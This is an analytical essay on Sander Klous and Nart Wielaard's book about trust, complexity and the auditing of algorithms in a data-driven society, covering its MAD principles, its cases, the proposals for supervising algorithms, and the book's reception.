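# Sander Klous and Nart Wielaard's "Building Trust in a Smart Society": its arguments and reception

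## What does the book argue, and what cases does it use?

*Building Trust in a Smart Society* (2018), a short book by the Dutch authors Sander Klous and Nart Wielaard, is about what they call the smart society, in which data and algorithms guide many everyday and institutional decisions. Klous and Wielaard regard complexity as the greatest challenge such a society faces. They propose organising it in a modular, agile and decentralised (MAD) way, by splitting problems into parts, developing solutions in small steps and spreading responsibility over many parties. The book was first published in Dutch as *Vertrouwen in de slimme samenleving* (2017).

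### The authors and their earlier book

Klous, born in 1973, is a physicist by training. He received his doctorate in high-energy physics in 2005, according to the University of Amsterdam's record, *prof. dr. S. Klous, 1973*. He worked for Nikhef, the Dutch institute for subatomic physics, on experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva. In an interview with Dorine Schenk, *Bijna mijn hele team komt van Nikhef* ("Almost my whole team comes from Nikhef"), he said he had been responsible for the data-acquisition system of ATLAS, one of the experiments behind the discovery of the Higgs boson. The job was to separate interesting information from noise as large amounts of data arrived at high speed. Klous compared ATLAS, which about 3,500 people worked on, to a factory.

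He then moved to the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, where he led the advisory arm's big data service from 2010. He still held that role in 2014, when the University of Amsterdam announced his appointment as a professor. His first chair, in "Big Data Ecosystems for Business and Society", was unpaid and sponsored, and ran until April 2024. Since May 2024 he has been professor of AI for Auditing, and KPMG's 2026 masterclass announcement, *Zero Person Company*, still lists him as a partner. The second half of the book presents auditors as possible supervisors of algorithms, a proposal in which he has a professional stake.

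Wielaard is a self-employed consultant and business writer who, according to a bookseller's page for *We are Big Data* (2016), specialises in the area where technology, society and business meet. That book, his first with Klous, was published in Dutch in 2014. In its introduction, Klous and Wielaard aimed to show that big data could, "in a controlled manner", improve society, from traffic safety to medical diagnosis, and they treated public resistance as something to understand and overcome. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, co-author of a well-known book in praise of big data, wrote the foreword. Cathy O'Neil, the mathematician whose *Weapons of Math Destruction* describes the damage that secret scoring systems do to people's lives, wrote the foreword to the second book. The change of foreword writer suggests how far the subject had shifted from the promise of data to the control of it.

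The Dutch publisher Business Contact released the second book in November 2017 (192 pages), and Infinite Ideas published the English edition on 10 December 2018 (158 pages). The subtitle changed from organising everything by the three principles in Dutch to managing by them in English. The English publisher's description also addresses leaders and business owners and warns that firms unwilling to adapt will fall behind, so someone who reads only that description could mistake a book about society for a management guide.

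### Complexity first, trust second

*Building Trust in a Smart Society* begins with complexity and the MAD principles in part 1 and turns to trust only in part 2. Part 1 takes up seven of the twelve chapters in the Dutch table of contents. The publisher likewise names one essential question, how to manage complexity as interactions become more global and richer in data.

Chapter 1 breaks this down into four questions: how to keep a grip on the financial industry, how to control the complexity of the Internet of Things (the network of ordinary devices that collect and exchange data), how to make organisations more flexible, and how to deal with simplification in politics. The publisher's description gives examples for three of these: the poorly controlled financial systems behind the 2008 crash, the first refrigerator that reorders its own contents, and the automated accounts, or bots, whose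 messages seem to sway major political decisions. The question about politics differs from the others because banks, devices and firms generate complexity, whereas a simple political slogan is one way of responding to it. It is also less obvious what a modular or agile answer to a slogan would be.

Dirk Helbing had reached a similar diagnosis in *The Self-Organizing Society* (2015). He argued that top-down steering by governments or companies would fail in the long run, that growing complexity calls for a more decentralised approach, and that the Internet of Things would help systems organise themselves from the bottom up. Klous and Wielaard add a three-part formula and the connection to trust.

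They make that connection through the third principle. According to Rob Heinsbroek's review in *Accountant* (2018), a Dutch magazine for the accountancy profession, Klous and Wielaard see trust moving from institutions to relationships in networks. Wielaard (2017), in *Wie controleert het algoritme* ("Who checks the algorithm"), goes further and calls "decentralised" almost entirely interchangeable with distributed trust, the writer Rachel Botsman's term for trust that rests on peers and networks instead of central institutions. The equation is loose, because where decisions are made is a separate matter from whom people trust. Patients may, for example, trust a centrally run hospital far more than a network of independent clinics. Spreading responsibility removes the single institution that used to vouch for the whole, so something else has to do so.

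### Three principles from software

Klous and Wielaard borrow their principles from software development, as Heinsbroek's review points out. Each principle has a fairly exact meaning there. A module is a part of a program that the other parts use only through an agreed interface, so a programmer can rewrite the inside without disturbing the rest. Agile developers release a small working version, see what happens and adjust, instead of specifying the whole system in advance. Decentralisation means that several parties carry responsibility, as in open-source software, where people in different organisations write and check the same code.

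Chapter 2, whose title puns on "going MAD", includes a section on Fred Brooks and complexity. Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s and later wrote *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), best known for the claim that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Part of the reason is that coordination grows faster than the number of people. If each of *n* people has to coordinate with every other, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten people and 1,225 for fifty. Modularity removes most of this coordination if the teams can work independently. Fifty people split into ten teams of five, with one person in each team dealing with the other teams, form only 145 pairs: ten inside each team and 45 among the ten contacts.

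Brooks's ideas support decentralisation less clearly, because he held that a good system needs conceptual integrity and that its design should therefore come from one mind or a very small group. Someone has to set the boundaries between the modules before the teams can work independently. Agile developers faced the same problem. The Agile Manifesto, a statement of principles from 2001, states that the best designs emerge from self-organising teams. According to Computable, a Dutch IT publication, practitioners came to read this as permission not to think ahead, and only slowly accepted again that designing a system requires some anticipation. The problem is greater for a whole society, because the right to set the boundaries is a form of power.

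### A junction with lights and a junction without

Traffic is the first of two "MAD domains" in chapter 2. Klous's slides, *Trusted Analytics*, illustrate the idea with "Two types of ecosystems", a slide that contrasts traffic lights with roundabouts, and the internet and the World Wide Web with Google, Apple and Amazon. The next slide describes Google's fact checker as a move "from traffic lights to roundabouts", which implies that the big companies correspond to traffic lights.

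Where two busy roads cross at traffic lights, a controller gives green to one set of traffic streams and red to every stream that would cut across it. It switches after an interval that is fixed in advance or calculated from sensors in the road. As long as drivers obey the lights, they need to know very little about one another. A roundabout has no controller, so each driver slows down, looks at the cars already on the ring, waits for a gap and enters. Emergent Urbanism (2009), a blog about cities, describes the roundabout as a shared rule about yielding and the light as an instruction to stop.

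Replacing a crossroads with a roundabout is modular because it splits one hard problem into four easier ones. The paths of cars cross, merge or divide at 32 points at an ordinary crossroads, but at eight on a single-lane roundabout, where a driver deals with one entry at a time. The change is also decentralised because drivers make the decisions instead of a controller. If the controller fails, the whole junction becomes disordered, whereas a hesitant driver on a roundabout mainly delays the cars behind.

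Agility fits the roundabout example less well. Drivers do adapt from second to second, and a town can work in small steps by converting its crossings one at a time and learning from each. But the roundabout itself is a fixed structure that road authorities don't frequently rebuild in response to feedback.

Emergent Urbanism credits roundabouts with better traffic flow in general, but Dutch practice is more selective. GNMI's *Verbinden van klimaat met wegontwerp* (2020), a report on road design and carbon emissions, lists the roundabout for small junctions, and traffic lights and the turbo-roundabout for large ones. The turbo-roundabout, which has separated lanes, carries more traffic, but a driver in the wrong lane cannot correct the mistake. Traffic lights do not have to be centrally controlled either. In *Self-organizing Traffic Lights*, Carlos Gershenson proposed lights that organise themselves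 as traffic changes, because a plan optimised for one density of traffic is soon out of date. It is not yet clear whether bottom-up control works beyond a single junction. TU Delft Campus, in *Swarm intelligence for traffic*, describes a project in which twenty institutions, companies and governments are testing whether it is feasible for traffic at all.

The most important limit of the roundabout example, for the book's thesis, is that it depends on conditions the drivers share. They can see each other and all want to get through without a collision, whereas a bank's counterparties in 2008 could not see each other's positions, and some of them profited from the danger. The drivers' decentralised decisions also work partly because a central authority designed the ring and wrote and enforces the rule they follow.

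### Energy and self-managing firms

Energy is the second MAD domain. The publisher's blurb for Klous and Wielaard's book credits the three principles with driving progress in the energy landscape, as well as in traffic management and the internet. The principles fit energy well because rooftop solar panels and home batteries are small units that households can add one at a time, and they turn consumers into producers. Helbing also links traffic and energy in Physics Today's *Qualified trust, not surveillance, is the basis of a stable society*, where he recommends decentralised rules for smart grids and, even more urgently, for finance. He wants built-in breaking points in the financial system, like the fuses in a house, so that a fault in one part does not bring down the others. Containing faults is the best argument for modularity in risky systems, and it has little to do with speed or innovation.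 But modules alone are not enough for an electricity grid, because supply and demand must balance at every moment, and a grid operator still has to ensure that they do.

Klous and Wielaard then move from infrastructure to organisations. Chapter 3 describes the world as "VUCA", a management acronym for volatile, uncertain, complex and ambiguous, and presents self-management as a way to cope with it. Heinsbroek mentions two of their examples, the music service Spotify and BSO, a Dutch IT consultancy that was self-managed in the 1980s. BSO's founder, Eckart Wintzen, split any unit that outgrew a few dozen people into two. The book also uses cases from outside the technology sector.

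Chapter 4 lists four conditions for self-management: a shared goal, the courage to let go of certainties, the right balance, and limits to transparency. Heinsbroek grants that Klous and Wielaard see the drawbacks of self-management, but he finds that their optimism dominates. Successful firms show that self-management can work, but they are weak evidence of how often it does, because one would also have to count the firms that tried it and went back to managers.

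### Platforms and the problem of the winner

A platform brings suppliers and customers together to deal with each other, so it looks like the MAD organisation in its purest form. Chapter 5 discusses whether it is "the ultimate open organisation" and uses health care, mobility and retail as examples of new forms of competition. Chapter 6 covers the dark side of platforms, under headings that include "winner takes all", the absence of unlimited choice and of an invisible hand, too much complexity, and a large impact on society.

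The first problem comes from how platforms grow. Passengers prefer the taxi app with the most drivers, drivers prefer the one with the most passengers, and each new member makes the leading app harder to leave. A system with thousands of independent suppliers can therefore turn from the roundabout in Klous's slides back into the traffic light, with a single owner who sets the rules for all of them.

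In chapter 7, Klous and Wielaard propose their alternative, a "MAD platform" that balances openness and trust. Its central feature is the separation of the platform's suppliers from its managers. Klous and Wielaard describe the model as "Appstore meets Wikipedia". An app store lets outside firms sell to a large public through one shop. Wikipedia adds management by a community of users, under a non-profit foundation that has no goods of its own to promote.

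A case from aviation shows what the separation should prevent. In the 1970s travel agents could book seats on most airlines through SABRE, a reservation system that belonged to American Airlines. *In algorithms we trust*, a 2018 article in Compact to which Klous contributed, recounts that the airline did not deny manipulating the search results in its own favour. Its president, Robert Crandall, told a Senate hearing that this was the reason for having such a system. A manager that did not also run an airline would have had no such motive.

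Separation does less to counter the winner-takes-all effect. Customers and suppliers would gather on a neutral platform for the same reasons as on a commercial one, and its manager would still hold a monopoly, though with fewer reasons to abuse it. Funding is a second difficulty, and chapter 7 has a section on the financial model. Wikipedia relies on donations and unpaid work, but it would be hard to arrange home care or run taxis through the night that way. A manager with nothing to sell also still needs an algorithm to decide which supplier a customer sees first. Somebody has to check that algorithm, a problem Klous and Wielaard take up in part 2.

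## How does the book propose to make algorithms trustworthy?

Wielaard writes in his 2017 article that everything comes to a standstill without trust, because people would not dare to start relationships, buy shares or even buy a carton of milk. Patients likewise want to know whether an algorithm is sound when their doctor uses it to help make a diagnosis. Few patients can check this themselves, so Klous and Wielaard have to explain what else their trust could be based on.

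### Three kinds of trust

Blind trust is trust without investigation. Wielaard's example is someone who drinks a carton of milk without finding out how it was made. Klous lists reputation, brand and experience as grounds for blind trust in his slides. Informed trust comes after investigation, as when an investor studies a company before buying its shares. It requires both transparency and expertise, since published figures are of little use to someone who can't understand them. Distributed trust is Botsman's trust in peers. A few thumbs-up on a website are enough for many people to share a car with a stranger or let a room to one.

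These kinds of trust depend on each other. The milk drinker doesn't need to investigate because food inspectors do, and the investor who studies a company's accounts relies on an auditor to check the figures. The blind trust of many people can therefore rest on the informed trust of a few. Most of Klous and Wielaard's proposals can be read as an attempt to create the same arrangement for algorithms.

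Klous and Wielaard do not think that people trust machines too little. Botsman, whom Wielaard interviewed for an article, told him that passengers in a self-driving car go from nervous to bored in about twenty minutes. A Harry Potter DVD was found in one such car after an accident. Wielaard agrees that people use algorithms carelessly, mostly for convenience, both in search engines and in professional risk-analysis software. Botsman wants designers to build a "trust pause" into their products, a moment when users have to think for themselves. She switched off Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, when her young daughter began letting it choose which dresses to wear. On this view, the aim is to make people's trust in an algorithm depend on whether it deserves that trust, which is harder than raising trust in general.

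### Transparency as a medicine

Wielaard doubts that publishing how algorithms work will make people trust them, and calls transparency a "dramatically bad medicine" for distrust. His example is the financial sector, which tried to win back trust after the 2008 crisis almost entirely by providing more information. He says this failed because the average citizen wants to trust a bank or pension fund blindly and does not want complicated stories. He adds that people respond to more information with more distrust.

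Wielaard cites no study for either claim, and the banking example is weak evidence. People had just watched banks fail and governments rescue them, so they had good reason to distrust banks regardless of what the banks published. To measure the effect of transparency, one would have to compare banks that explained themselves with similar banks that did not.

Botsman supports Wielaard by appealing to her definition of trust as "a confident relationship with the unknown". She says that if banks and governments have to explain how they work, society has given up on trusting them. She also cites Andy Haldane, then chief economist of the Bank of England, who told her that openness at the start of the crisis would have been like shouting "fire" in a theatre. But the bad news in Haldane's example was true. Openness would have destroyed trust in the banks because that trust was misplaced, and an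 inspector of algorithms should sometimes want the same result.

The opposite view also has defenders. *Verantwoorde algoritmisering* ("Responsible algorithmisation"), an article in the Dutch public-administration journal Bestuurskunde, presents transparency and sensitivity to values as two components of responsible practice that can contribute to citizens' trust. It ends with a research agenda on the relation between the two, so it also leaves the matter open. Part of the disagreement disappears when we consider who receives the information. A technical description that only confuses a bank's customers may give an expert the information needed to warn them.

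### Three ways to fail

An expert also has to know what to look for. Chapter 9 of the Dutch edition, *Vertrouwen in de slimme samenleving*, distinguishes three risks: the algorithm does not do what it should, it learns the wrong things, or its user applies it wrongly. In the book's foreword, Cathy O'Neil describes an American system for scoring teachers that illustrates the first and third risks well and the second more loosely.

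The system was supposed to measure how much value each teacher added, using an opaque formula based on pupils' standardised test scores. It did barely better than chance, so the algorithm did not do its job. School authorities nevertheless used versions of it to dismiss teachers or refuse them permanent posts, which would have been a misuse even with a somewhat better formula. O'Neil writes that the algorithm's statistical weakness was already known, but that a contract required secrecy about it. When a head teacher asked for an explanation, she was told that it was mathematics and she would not understand it. O'Neil reports that the system drove away the best teachers, who could easily find other work, instead of the bad ones.

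The teacher system is a limited example of the second risk, because it shows only that somebody chose test scores as the definition of good teaching. An algorithm that learns from data may also pick up any pattern that helps it reach its target, including an unjust one. A closer example is the model that the Dutch tax authority used to give every application for childcare benefit a fraud score. According to the IIA, the professional body for internal auditors, the model was self-learning and had nationality as one of its indicators, so applicants without Dutch nationality received higher risk scores. The authority wrongly labelled tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. The IIA adds that stubborn institutional and political factors also contributed to the affair.

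Each of these failures calls for a different inspection. Testing an algorithm on known cases can expose a formula that does not work, but harmful patterns may appear only when someone examines the training data and compares results between groups. Someone has to inspect the school board itself to find out that it is dismissing people based on a rough estimate, because neither test would reveal this.

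O'Neil lists four checks that the teacher system needed:

1. The data should be clean, sufficient and suitable for the purpose.
2. The scores should stay consistent when someone makes small changes to the assumptions.
3. Evaluators should compare the scores, at least on a small scale, with an independent "truth", meaning another high-quality way of judging teachers.
4. The system should serve its overall purpose of finding and improving bad teaching, and not undermine it.

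Nobody carried out any of them. The second check is easy, since it only requires rerunning the formula with slightly different inputs. The third is the most informative but also the hardest, because a school district that already had a reliable and affordable way to judge its teachers would have had little need for the algorithm. The fourth takes time, because the departure of good teachers becomes visible only after some years. O'Neil still considers the task manageable. She thinks checking an algorithmic process is not fundamentally different from checking a human one, and she hopes the three MAD principles can help build checks that work on a large scale.

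### Supervision in small steps

Chapter 11 of the Dutch edition applies the principles one by one to supervision, under the name "MAD supervision". Klous developed a version of the idea in *Data-analyse binnen een maatschappelijke normenkader* (2017) ("Data analysis within a framework of social norms"), a short paper on the Dutch tax authority.

Klous very probably submitted the paper to the Finance committee of the Dutch House of Representatives, although it names no addressee. The committee had planned a round table on data analysis at the tax authority for 4 July 2017, with separate blocks for science, business and the authority. The plan appears in Berck (2017), *Verzoek om toestemming deelname vertegenwoordigers Belastingdienst aan het rondetafelgesprek*, a letter in which the committee's clerk asked permission for tax officials to attend. *Deskundigenbijeenkomst data & analytics*, a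 paper for the same meeting by the data science firm Ynformed, mentions a request to put forward points that might interest the committee. Klous's paper fits that request, and he signed it both as a professor and as a KPMG partner, so he could have spoken in either of the first two blocks. But none of these documents names him as a participant.

Klous argues that citizens often cannot judge for themselves whether an analysis is sound, and that good internal organisation, such as peer review, is not enough when the effects on people's lives are so large. He therefore wants the government to supervise five themes: cybersecurity, IT controls, data governance, software quality and ethics. He traces every incident with data analysis in the preceding years to one or more of them. Standards already exist for most of the themes and mainly need to be combined. He writes that a way to explain advanced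 algorithms and test whether they respect society's values is still missing, and will have to come partly from public debate.

Supervision on this scale raises two problems, complexity and volume. Klous bases his answer to both on a duty the Netherlands had introduced the year before, which requires organisations that lose personal data to report the breach themselves. He treats this duty as the first piece of a future standard for data analysis. This part of the proposal is modular and agile because legislators can extend the standard in small, separate steps instead of writing a complete code at once.

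The work is decentralised because a single authority could hardly inspect every analysis in the country, while the effort for each organisation is fairly small. Self-reporting also makes the organisations that profit from data pay for keeping it in order. Klous acknowledges that people had debated the effectiveness of the duty from the start. As a "logical addition", he proposes that independent third parties check the reports, as auditors check annual accounts, and judge whether the analyses stay within society's norms. He remarks that accountants know better than anyone how difficult such a role is.

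The comparison with data breaches has a weakness. An organisation that discovers a breach knows it has an event to report, but a biased algorithm may run for years without any event that alerts the organisation, so even an honest one can fail to report it. Third parties would therefore have to examine the algorithms that the organisation considers harmless as well as those it reports, which makes the scheme more expensive than the comparison suggests.

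The WRR (2017), the scientific council that advises the Dutch government on policy, proposed a more central remedy in its note for the same round table. It wanted a statutory duty of care for the quality of data analysis. The tax authority would have to correct for bias in its own data and in data it gets from others, use methods that meet scientific standards, and be able to explain how it reached its results. The data protection authority would get a larger role and more statistical expertise. The WRR also proposed transparency in layers. The tax authority would show the supervisor its methods in detail, and the supervisor would report to parliament without revealing the specifics, which people could use to game the system. This avoids much of Wielaard's objection to transparency, because citizens would not have to study the details.

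The two proposals are compatible, since a public supervisor could set the rules and oversee the private parties that check the reports. They differ in who would provide the expertise and who would pay for it. Ynformed also asked for independent assessment, and suggested that the tax authority work with universities to ensure it was independent.

The WRR's note also contains a practical answer to O'Neil's hardest check. It cites a recommendation by the Netherlands Court of Audit that the tax authority keep examining some random tax returns, even though returns that a model selects as risky yield more per inspection. If the authority inspected only the returns its model selected, it would never find out which risky returns the model had missed. Random samples provide independent evidence for checking the model, although they cannot reveal income that leaves no trace in the records.

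### A million eyes

Klous and Wielaard also consider supervision by the public. Wielaard describes a "million-eyes principle", in which a large, loosely organised group of individuals does the checking instead of a central body. His model is Wikipedia, whose users maintain its articles by correcting one another, and he describes two companies that were moving towards this approach in 2017.

CivicScape developed software for predictive policing, which uses data to decide where the police should patrol. When critics alleged that its algorithm discriminated, the company published it on GitHub, a website where programmers share and improve code, explaining that "many eyes make our tools better for all." Kaspersky, a maker of security software, faced allegations of interference by the Russian government and announced that it would share its source code with the wider security community and let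 outside specialists examine it. Customers would be able to read the specialists' findings in "transparency centres" in several regions.

Only CivicScape's approach resembles Wikipedia, because anyone could look at the code. Kaspersky's resembles an audit, since a small group of experts would do the checking and customers would rely on the result. Wielaard's low opinion of transparency fits Kaspersky's approach better, because someone who wants to trust blindly will not read code on GitHub but may well accept the verdict of specialists.

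Both cases also show the limits of opening code to inspection. Someone who reads a policing program's code cannot tell whether the arrest records behind its predictions reflect where crime happens or where officers used to patrol, or what the police do with the predictions. In Kaspersky's case, the main worry was what a government might force the company to do later, which inspecting the current code cannot settle. The United States banned sales of Kaspersky's software in 2024.

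Inviting people to inspect an algorithm also does not guarantee that anyone will. In 2014 programmers discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, which a large share of the world's websites used to encrypt their traffic. The flaw had been in the publicly available code for about two years. Wikipedia attracts many volunteers because its articles interest them, but a municipal benefits algorithm probably would not. Somebody has to make sure that people also inspect the dull but important algorithms.

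### The auditor's formula

Auditors already have a method for deciding how closely to look. Chapter 10 of the Dutch edition presents accountancy as a "thinking model" for checking algorithms, and Wielaard calls the formula behind the financial audit perfectly usable for examining their risks in a structured way. In the usual English notation it is:

AR = IR × CR × DR

Audit risk (AR) is the chance that the auditor approves something that contains a serious error. Inherent risk (IR) is the chance that such an error arises in the first place. Control risk (CR) is the chance that the organisation's own checks fail to stop it, and detection risk (DR) is the chance that the auditor then misses it too. The formula multiplies the three because an error has to get through every stage to do harm. The auditor can influence only the last one, by testing more or less. The international standard that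 Volleberg (2021) quotes requires auditors to gather enough evidence to bring audit risk down to "an acceptably low level". Once they have chosen that level and estimated the first two risks, they can calculate how much detection risk they can afford:

DR = AR ÷ (IR × CR)

The percentages below are illustrative and do not come from Klous and Wielaard.

| Algorithm | Audit risk accepted | Inherent risk | Control risk | Detection risk allowed |
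|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits algorithm | 5% | 80% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Film recommender | 5% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Benefits algorithm without working controls | 5% | 80% | 100% | 6.25% |

Out of 1,000 benefits algorithms like the one in the first row, 800 would contain a serious error. The organisations' own checks would catch half of these, leaving 400. An auditor who misses one in eight would let 50 through, which is 5% of the 1,000. For the film recommenders, the organisations' checks would reduce the number with a serious error from 200 to 100, so an auditor could miss half of those and still let only 50 through. The auditor therefore has to test the benefits algorithms much more thoroughly to reach the same level of certainty.

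The third row resembles the childcare-benefits affair. The IIA notes that supervisors and controls existed, but nobody dared to question the system. An auditor who counted the controls on paper might have estimated the control risk at 50%, when in practice it was close to 100%.

The example also shows how much depends on the estimates, which are a matter of judgement even in ordinary audits. Accountant's *Wat is nu het risico* (2026) explains that auditors have to estimate the likelihood and size of a possible error and place it on a "spectrum" of inherent risk. Auditors of accounts can draw on long experience with similar companies, but there is no such record for a new kind of algorithm. The estimates may also be linked. An organisation that does not see why nationality is a bad indicator is likely to build it into the model and then overlook it in its checks, so an auditor who judges the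 two risks separately will probably underestimate the second.

Kloosterman's article on the history of audit risk models warns against confusing risk analysis in auditing with risk analysis in running a business. The warning also applies to audits of algorithms. Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives a wrong opinion. If an auditor correctly reports that a benefits algorithm is unfair, the audit has succeeded, but the applicants are no better off until somebody changes the algorithm.

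The formula also works only if people agree on what counts as an error. Accounting rules largely settle this for annual accounts. For a fraud model, somebody must decide how many innocent families the authority may investigate to catch one fraudster, and whether it may use nationality at all. Estimating probabilities cannot settle these questions. The NBA, the Dutch professional body for accountants, devotes one chapter of its study of algorithms to whether audits of them are possible and another to whether anyone knows what requirements an algorithm must meet. An auditor needs to know those requirements before the formula is of any use. Klous and Wielaard recognise the gap, since chapter 10 treats new ethical questions as a problem separate from controlling and explaining algorithms.

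### Botsman's objection

Botsman sees no role for accountants in judging the ethics and intentions of algorithms. She told Wielaard this was because trust in institutions such as banks, politics and accountancy had fallen below zero. She wants entirely new rules and a new approach to assurance that is distributed and personal instead of central and top-down.

She added that if she were an accountant, she would worry mainly about the blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and about smart contracts, programs on it that carry out agreements automatically. She expects some blockchain ideas to fail but has no doubt that trust will become cheaper, so that accountants and supervisors will have to prove their worth or be replaced by the ledger. This threat looks exaggerated for algorithms, because a smart contract can guarantee that a program runs as written but not that the program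 is fair.

Botsman did not embrace the million-eyes principle either. She expects distributed trust to come mainly from innovations by organisations, such as platforms that use AI to help people choose a reliable babysitter. But those platforms run on algorithms too, so parents still need a reason to trust the platforms.

Wielaard asked in reply why accountants could not direct the million eyes. In the Kaspersky model, an accountancy firm could organise the outside specialists and report what they found. Accountants would need help from experts, but they already work that way in many fields, and they would bring their formula with them. Unlike a crowd of volunteers, the firm would have a duty to finish the job and would be liable if it went wrong.

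His reply addresses competence better than distrust. If the public trusts accountants as little as Botsman claims, it may also distrust a crowd that they direct. The usual way of paying for audits would make this worse, because the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. The problem could be reduced if the specialists published their findings themselves and outsiders could repeat the tests. The accountants would then be coordinating work that others can verify, so the public would not have to take their word for the result.

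## How was the book received, and how did Klous develop its ideas?

The only easily found independent review of the book is Heinsbroek's single page in *Accountant*, the magazine of the profession to which Klous and Wielaard offered a new line of work. He found *Vertrouwen in de slimme samenleving* topical, accessible and smoothly written, but too optimistic, as if everything would turn out fine so long as we do it the MAD way. He also remarked that the world has always been volatile, uncertain, complex and ambiguous. Despite his light tone, this is a serious objection, because society needs new principles of organisation only if complexity has outgrown the old ones. He was equally sceptical of a similar book co-written by Mayer-Schönberger, which he criticised on the next page for basing a redesign of the whole world economy on a few quick success stories, such as Uber.

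The book seems to have sold well in the Netherlands. According to Compact's *Prof. dr. S. Klous*, a short biography in KPMG's magazine, it led the Dutch management-book charts after its release, and the order of organisation advisers nominated it for book of the year. The biography gives no sales figures, and authors usually supply such texts themselves. There is less evidence of how the English edition was received. The bookseller Blackwell's lists *Building Trust in a Smart Society* as not available for sale, and academic writers seem to have paid little attention to either edition.

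### The question of self-interest

Heinsbroek called the plan to have accountants supervise algorithms a fine solution, "at least for the readers of this magazine", who would still have work in the future. In the same issue, the columnist Arnout van Kempen recalled how much money consultants, himself included, had made from the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000. He expected Europe's new privacy law to be lucrative for consultants too, although he considered the subject serious. His column is not about algorithms, but they could also create a market for advice in which the problem is real and few clients can judge what the advice is worth.

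Klous stands to gain from such a trade, as a partner in a firm that sells both audits and advice. He has been open about this. Van Praat and Klous (2018), both of KPMG, wrote in *In algorithms we trust* that successful standards would give auditors the chance to "extend their impact beyond financial statements". His interest is a reason to examine the argument closely, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. The WRR, which does not sell audits, also wanted outside supervision of the tax authority's data analysis, so the case for checking algorithms does not depend on KPMG alone.

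Self-interest is more likely to have affected Van Praat and Klous's views on who should do the checking and how much they need to know. They do not compare auditors with public inspectors or university researchers, who could also do the work. They also require little technical knowledge of auditors, which suits the profession because most auditors lack such knowledge.

### An audit opinion for algorithms

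Van Praat and Klous compare public agitation about algorithms to the distrust of companies' annual reports well over a century ago, which gave rise to the audit profession. They propose algorithm assurance, an independent opinion on whether an organisation develops and uses its algorithms responsibly. The organisation could publish this opinion to earn trust. The comparison shows why people might want such an opinion, but it does not establish the criteria for one. Van Praat and Klous concede in Compact that society's values for algorithms are "far from crystal clear" and keep changing.

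Their example of a trustworthy algorithm is a navigation system. It needs valid map data, must calculate routes reliably under varying circumstances, and must produce results that serve the user's best interests. An auditor could test the first two requirements by comparing the map with the streets and the predicted travel times with real ones. The third is harder to test because a detour past a petrol station that pays for the traffic may add only a minute. The driver won't notice it, and the auditor needs to know about the payment.

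SABRE, the reservation system that favoured American Airlines, failed this third requirement. It could provide accurate flight data and almost instant bookings while still putting its owner's flights first. Van Praat and Klous use the case to show how norms change. They think that if Mark Zuckerberg had defended such a bias at his own Senate hearings, the results for Facebook would have been disastrous. The case also shows a limit of assurance. SABRE did exactly what American Airlines wanted, so a 1970s auditor who checked only whether the company controlled its system would have approved it.

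### Which errors matter

Financial auditors look for errors large enough that they could change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. An investor needs more accurate figures than someone who reads the annual report before a job interview. Auditors set the threshold, called materiality, while planning the audit, and it determines what they test and how thoroughly.

Van Praat and Klous want to base an algorithm's materiality on its impact and reach. An algorithm that advises on jail sentences can change a person's life, while Netflix's recommendations affect only how someone spends an evening. Facebook's news feed matters because of its reach. A false story that misleads one person may do little harm, but the feed shapes how hundreds of millions of people see the world.

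They do not explain how to combine the two measures, and simply multiplying them gives odd results. Suppose a sentencing algorithm wrongly adds a year in prison for each of 1,000 people, a total of 1,000 years. If a news feed wastes five minutes for each of 100 million users, the total is about 950 years. Few people would consider these errors equally serious, so the auditor also has to decide how much more a severe harm to one person counts than a slight harm to many.

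The distribution of errors matters too. A 1% mistake in a company's revenue may be immaterial to all its investors, but an algorithm that is wrong about 1% of applicants may consistently be wrong about almost everyone in one small minority. Van Praat and Klous hope that discussions of materiality will help society decide when an algorithm is good enough, but they expect the courts to set most of the limits through case law. Auditors who need criteria now would therefore have to wait until people have been harmed and have sued.

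### Three lines of defence

To reach an opinion, the auditor would rely on the three lines of defence, a division of labour that large organisations already use for financial risks. For algorithms, data analysts and programmers form the first line and are responsible for good models, sound code and reliable data. Specialists in risks such as security, privacy and ethics form the second line and oversee the first line's work. Auditors form the third line and judge whether the controls of the other two are effective.

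Van Praat and Klous consider connecting the first line to the second the hardest part. Developers organise their work by task, such as testing or data management, and want the best algorithm for a specific need. Risk specialists organise theirs by type of danger, and part of their aim is to comply with rules. If each group keeps its own checklist, developers face extra bureaucracy, which would do more damage in a fast-moving field than in yearly financial audits. The remedy is to build controls into the developers' daily work and use one control for several purposes. For example, comparing error rates between neighbourhoods before every release could help developers check quality and ethics specialists check fairness.

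Dutch experience suggests that they identified a real difficulty. For *Understanding algorithms* (2021), the Netherlands Court of Audit examined three government algorithms in detail and found that developers had not involved all the relevant specialists. It warned that an algorithm developed without legal and ethical experts may fail to meet legal and ethical standards. It also found a problem that the three-line model does not address. Ministries that had outsourced an algorithm assumed that the supplier had it under control but could not provide evidence of this. The first line is then in another company, where the ministry's risk staff and auditors cannot easily follow the work.

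The third line can be weak as well. An evaluation of algorithm governance for the municipality of Rotterdam concluded that the municipality still had to work out the role of its internal auditors. The evaluators also found too little awareness of the subject among staff. People had done a lot but recorded little of it, so auditors who judge controls mainly from documents would have little written evidence to assess.

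### What is under the hood

Van Praat and Klous open their article by asking whether we can trust what happens "under the hood" of the systems that guide us. They conclude that auditors don't have to answer that question, because they cannot and should not be expected to understand the logic of advanced algorithms. Auditors would instead assess whether the organisation has taken responsibility. They compare this to household appliances, where people can see the need for a circuit breaker without understanding the electronics.

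A circuit breaker works because a dangerous fault in any appliance shows up as too much current. An unfair algorithm produces no such signal, and may run faster and cost less than a fair one. Someone who understands electricity also has to decide at what current the breaker should trip.

Their other comparison, with the arrival of computers, points partly in the opposite direction, because auditors adapted by learning more about the machine. They once debated whether they could audit "around the computer" by comparing its inputs with its outputs. Compact's *Automation and IT audit* recounts that system programmers could manipulate results out of the organisation's sight, and that the Dutch accountants' institute had already published a study of automation and internal control in 1970. Van Praat and Klous note that every auditor now has a basic understanding of computer systems.

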